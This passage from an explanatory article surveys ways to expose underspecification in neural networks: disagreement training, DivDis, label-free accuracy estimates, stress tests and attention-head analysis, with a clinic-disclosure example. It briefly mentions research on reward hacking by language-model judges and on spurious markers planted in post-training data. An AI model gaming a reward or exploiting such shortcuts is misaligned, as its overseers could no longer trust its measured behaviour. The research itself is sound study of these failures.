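They then drop both penalties and fine-tune each network on the parts of the images it responds to most strongly. They can also train a single network on the combined parts used by the best networks.

Their first test uses collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four pictures is enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, a different picture predicts the label and the other three are random. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test set, averaged over the four.

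| Training method | Networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Independence penalty only | 8 | 63.0% |
| Independence penalty only | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Both penalties, with a VAE | 8 | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training on data like the test sets (upper bound) | | 85.5% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way learned only the handwritten digit and performed at chance level on the other three test sets. The manifold penalty made a large difference, but the unlabelled images used to learn the manifold included the test images, and therefore every combination that was missing from the training set. The method worked well with four to 24 networks but failed with more. This fits the theory, because the number of dimensions in the manifold limits how many gradients can be perpendicular to one another, and the researchers had estimated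 that number at about 24.

The second test uses the Camelyon17 tissue images and requires a network to recognise tumours in slides from new hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept the features of one trained network fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on the test hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds, so comparing seeds would have suggested that the data determined the classifier. Training with the independence penalty produced classifiers whose accuracy varied widely, both above and below that figure. With the manifold constraint, fine-tuning and the final combination of features, the best result averaged 82.5%.

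The third test uses the yes-or-no questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. With three networks, the two constraints raised the best accuracy from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with uncommon answers, but only from 67.9% to 68.7% on the ordinary validation set. The networks often gave the same answer while relying on different parts of the photograph. In one example, all three wrongly answered that a man was wearing glasses.

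All these results assume that someone picks the best network, which the training method does not do. On Camelyon17, accuracy on the original hospitals did not correlate with accuracy on either of two sets of new hospitals, and the best classifier for one set was usually not the best for the other. This supports Teney and colleagues' argument that ordinary accuracy alone cannot select a model for shifted data. They accept that it may still be a useful heuristic, because real data have some common structure, but say that its limits are unknown. A network can also score well on one shifted dataset by accident. A few labels from the new setting help much more. Accuracy on 1% of the test hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set.

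### Networks trained to disagree on new data

Two other methods use unlabelled cases from the new setting to make networks disagree there. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network normally, then a second that must fit the same examples and differ from the first on the unlabelled cases. If the networks give "disclose" probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the penalty for agreement is

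−ln(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂).

When both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. When the second is 0.1, it falls to 0.20.

They prove a theorem for a case with the same structure as the clinic's log. Two yes-or-no features always match the label in training, and the first network uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training in equal numbers, the second network learns to use only the other feature. So if the first network followed the consent rule, the second would learn the staff rule. But if the unlabelled requests all came from the insurer, the second network would only have to refuse those requests, and the rule "consent and staff" would refuse them just as the staff rule would.

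Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. They point out that one head could disagree with another by reversing its answers on the unlabelled data while still relying on the same features. They therefore penalise statistical dependence between the heads' answers on those data. If the data contain all four of the clinic's combinations equally often, the consent rule and the staff rule are the only independent pair among the four hypotheses. If all the requests come from the insurer, each rule gives one constant answer, and constant answers count as independent, so the penalty no longer encourages the heads to differ.

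Lee and colleagues then label a few of the cases on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets the most right. On the bird photographs, two heads and 16 labels gave 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. On images of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head. Each training step takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

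Neither method guarantees that the sample includes the right hypothesis. If the clinic's policy is "consent and staff" but the sample contains only the consent rule and the staff rule, a ruling against staff requests without consent would leave only the consent rule. It would take a second ruling, against outside requests with consent, to show that the consent rule is also wrong.

The choice of unlabelled data matters too. In Pagliardini and colleagues' version of the digit-and-vehicle test, ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance. The better of their two networks scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test setting, but only 58.0% when the images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. On Camelyon17, ordinary training scored 80.3%, and the better network scored 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test setting and 88.8% with other unlabelled images. On Office-Home,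 which contains pictures of household and office items in several styles, the method made almost no difference to a single network's accuracy.

Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that the second network can learn to tell the unlabelled data from the training data, if that is easier than learning another feature. If the insurer used a different form, the second network could follow the consent rule on the clinic's form and reverse it on the insurer's. The two networks would then disagree, but the second would not have learned another plausible policy.

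A related approach for language models uses disagreement to choose training prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses several judge models to score at least two answers to each prompt, with separate data used to put the judges' scores on a common scale. The protocol then selects the prompts on which the judges disagree most. Because these prompts may also be harder or lead to longer answers, it includes a control group of prompts with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement.

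### Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement can also be used to estimate how often networks are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks with different seeds disagree on roughly as many new inputs as each gets wrong. They trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying only the starting weights. The average test error was 33.7%, and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%.

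They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the share of networks voting for an answer matches how often that answer is right. Take the cases in which 80% of the networks say yes. Two networks chosen at random disagree on

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of them. If the ensemble is calibrated, the right answer is yes in 80% of these cases. A random network wrongly says no in 20% of those, and wrongly says yes in 80% of the rest, so its error rate is also 32%.

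This condition fails when the copies share a shortcut. If every copy of the clinic's model learned the staff rule, the copies would never disagree on the insurer's requests, so the estimated error would be zero. But if the clinic's policy were the consent rule, the true error would be 100%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the estimate under distribution shift, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, it was approximately right for all but three pairs of training and test styles: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The unlabelled data don't show in advance for which pairs the estimate will fail.

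Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and was worse still on a shifted dataset. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship may be useful in practice even though calibration does not fully explain it.

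*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial check that needs no new labels. The method plots how often pairs of networks agree on ordinary data against how often they agree on shifted data, after a transformation that straightens the relationship. When these points lie close to a line, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data usually lie close to nearly the same line. Engineers can then fit the line from agreement alone and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its known accuracy on ordinary data. For ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, the agreement line converts an ordinary accuracy of 76% into an estimate of 66%, while the line fitted to actual accuracies gives 64%.

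On datasets where the pattern held, the average error of their estimates was at most two percentage points. The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17 or on photographs from wildlife cameras, but the agreement points were also scattered there, so users can see that they should not trust the estimate. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues have no full explanation for them. Any two networks with equal ordinary accuracy also get the same estimate from the line, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

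### Stress tests of three kinds

Stress tests can show which behaviour differs between networks, while average accuracy does not. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test and give an example of each: comparing results across skin types, testing on corrupted photographs, and comparing sentences about men with sentences about women.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares scores across the groups. On the clinic's held-out requests, comparing staff with non-staff requesters would show no difference, because all four hypotheses score 100% in both groups.

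A shifted test measures average performance on altered or newly collected data. Requests from the insurer would separate the two hypotheses that predict disclosure of the records from the two that predict refusal.

A contrastive test edits a single input. If the clinic takes a granted request and removes the patient's consent, the staff rule and "consent or staff" still allow disclosure, while the other two rules do not. Removing the requester's staff status instead distinguishes the two rules within each pair, so two edited requests are enough to identify which of the four rules a network follows. The clinic needs no new data for this, but someone has to think of changing consent and staff status separately.

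*UNMASK* (2026) partly automates that step for text classifiers. The researchers prompt a language model with batches of unlabelled training texts to find superficial patterns that the task does not require. For each pattern, the model returns a plain-language description and a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. A second language model edits texts to check whether the pattern changes the classifier's output. A person therefore receives a readable description of a pattern the classifier may rely on, rather than a list of unexplained disagreements. However, the first model looks only for patterns that recur across the texts, and it may miss some.

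Researchers can also build an ambiguity into training data and see how a training method resolves it. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds an irrelevant marker, such as a date, to the preferred answers in a language model's training data. The model could then learn either to answer correctly or just to include a date. Such experiments compare training methods on a shortcut the researchers chose, but they cannot reveal shortcuts already present in real data.

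### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can sometimes tell two networks apart on inputs where both give the same answer. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On one training image of a digit and a vehicle, it showed that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the second head without labelling another image. The clinic could likewise choose between its linear models by reading the two weights.

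Li and colleagues used a similar idea to predict how their 270 transformers would treat unseen bracket strings. They examined the attention heads, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is the information needed to check nesting. Networks with a head that did this on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the unseen ones.

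Li and colleagues disabled these heads and found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule instead of supporting it. An internal pattern can therefore help predict a network's behaviour without causing it. Some one-layer networks also followed a third rule on the unseen strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative training examples. All these networks were small, with at most three layers, and the researchers had designed the task around two known rules.

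Larger networks can spread a feature over many components. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray model and identified three heads that seemed to respond to annotations on the images. Disabling all three changed 10% of the predictions, but it affected images without annotations at least as often as those with them. The researchers concluded that other components also carried the signal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could help engineers predict behaviour on unfamiliar data and design tests for it, but calls detecting failures on such data a significant challenge for current methods.

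### Rules and networks compared

The table compares what these methods offer with what a solver offers for written rules.

| | Written rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rivals | Every rule set within the chosen language and cost limit, if the search finishes | A sample, with no count of the functions it missed |
| Cost | A search that can grow exponentially; for recursive rules, a complete comparison may be impossible | An extra training run for each seed, or about twice the computation per step for two DivDis heads; choosing between networks usually takes some labels as well |
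| Need for unlabelled data | None, because the solver can construct a case on which two rules differ | Needed for disagreement rates and for training networks to disagree; contrastive tests can edit existing inputs instead |
| What a person sees | Two readable rules and a case that separates them | An input with conflicting outputs, sometimes with a highlighted image or a description of a suspected shortcut; the person must still work out which rule each network follows |
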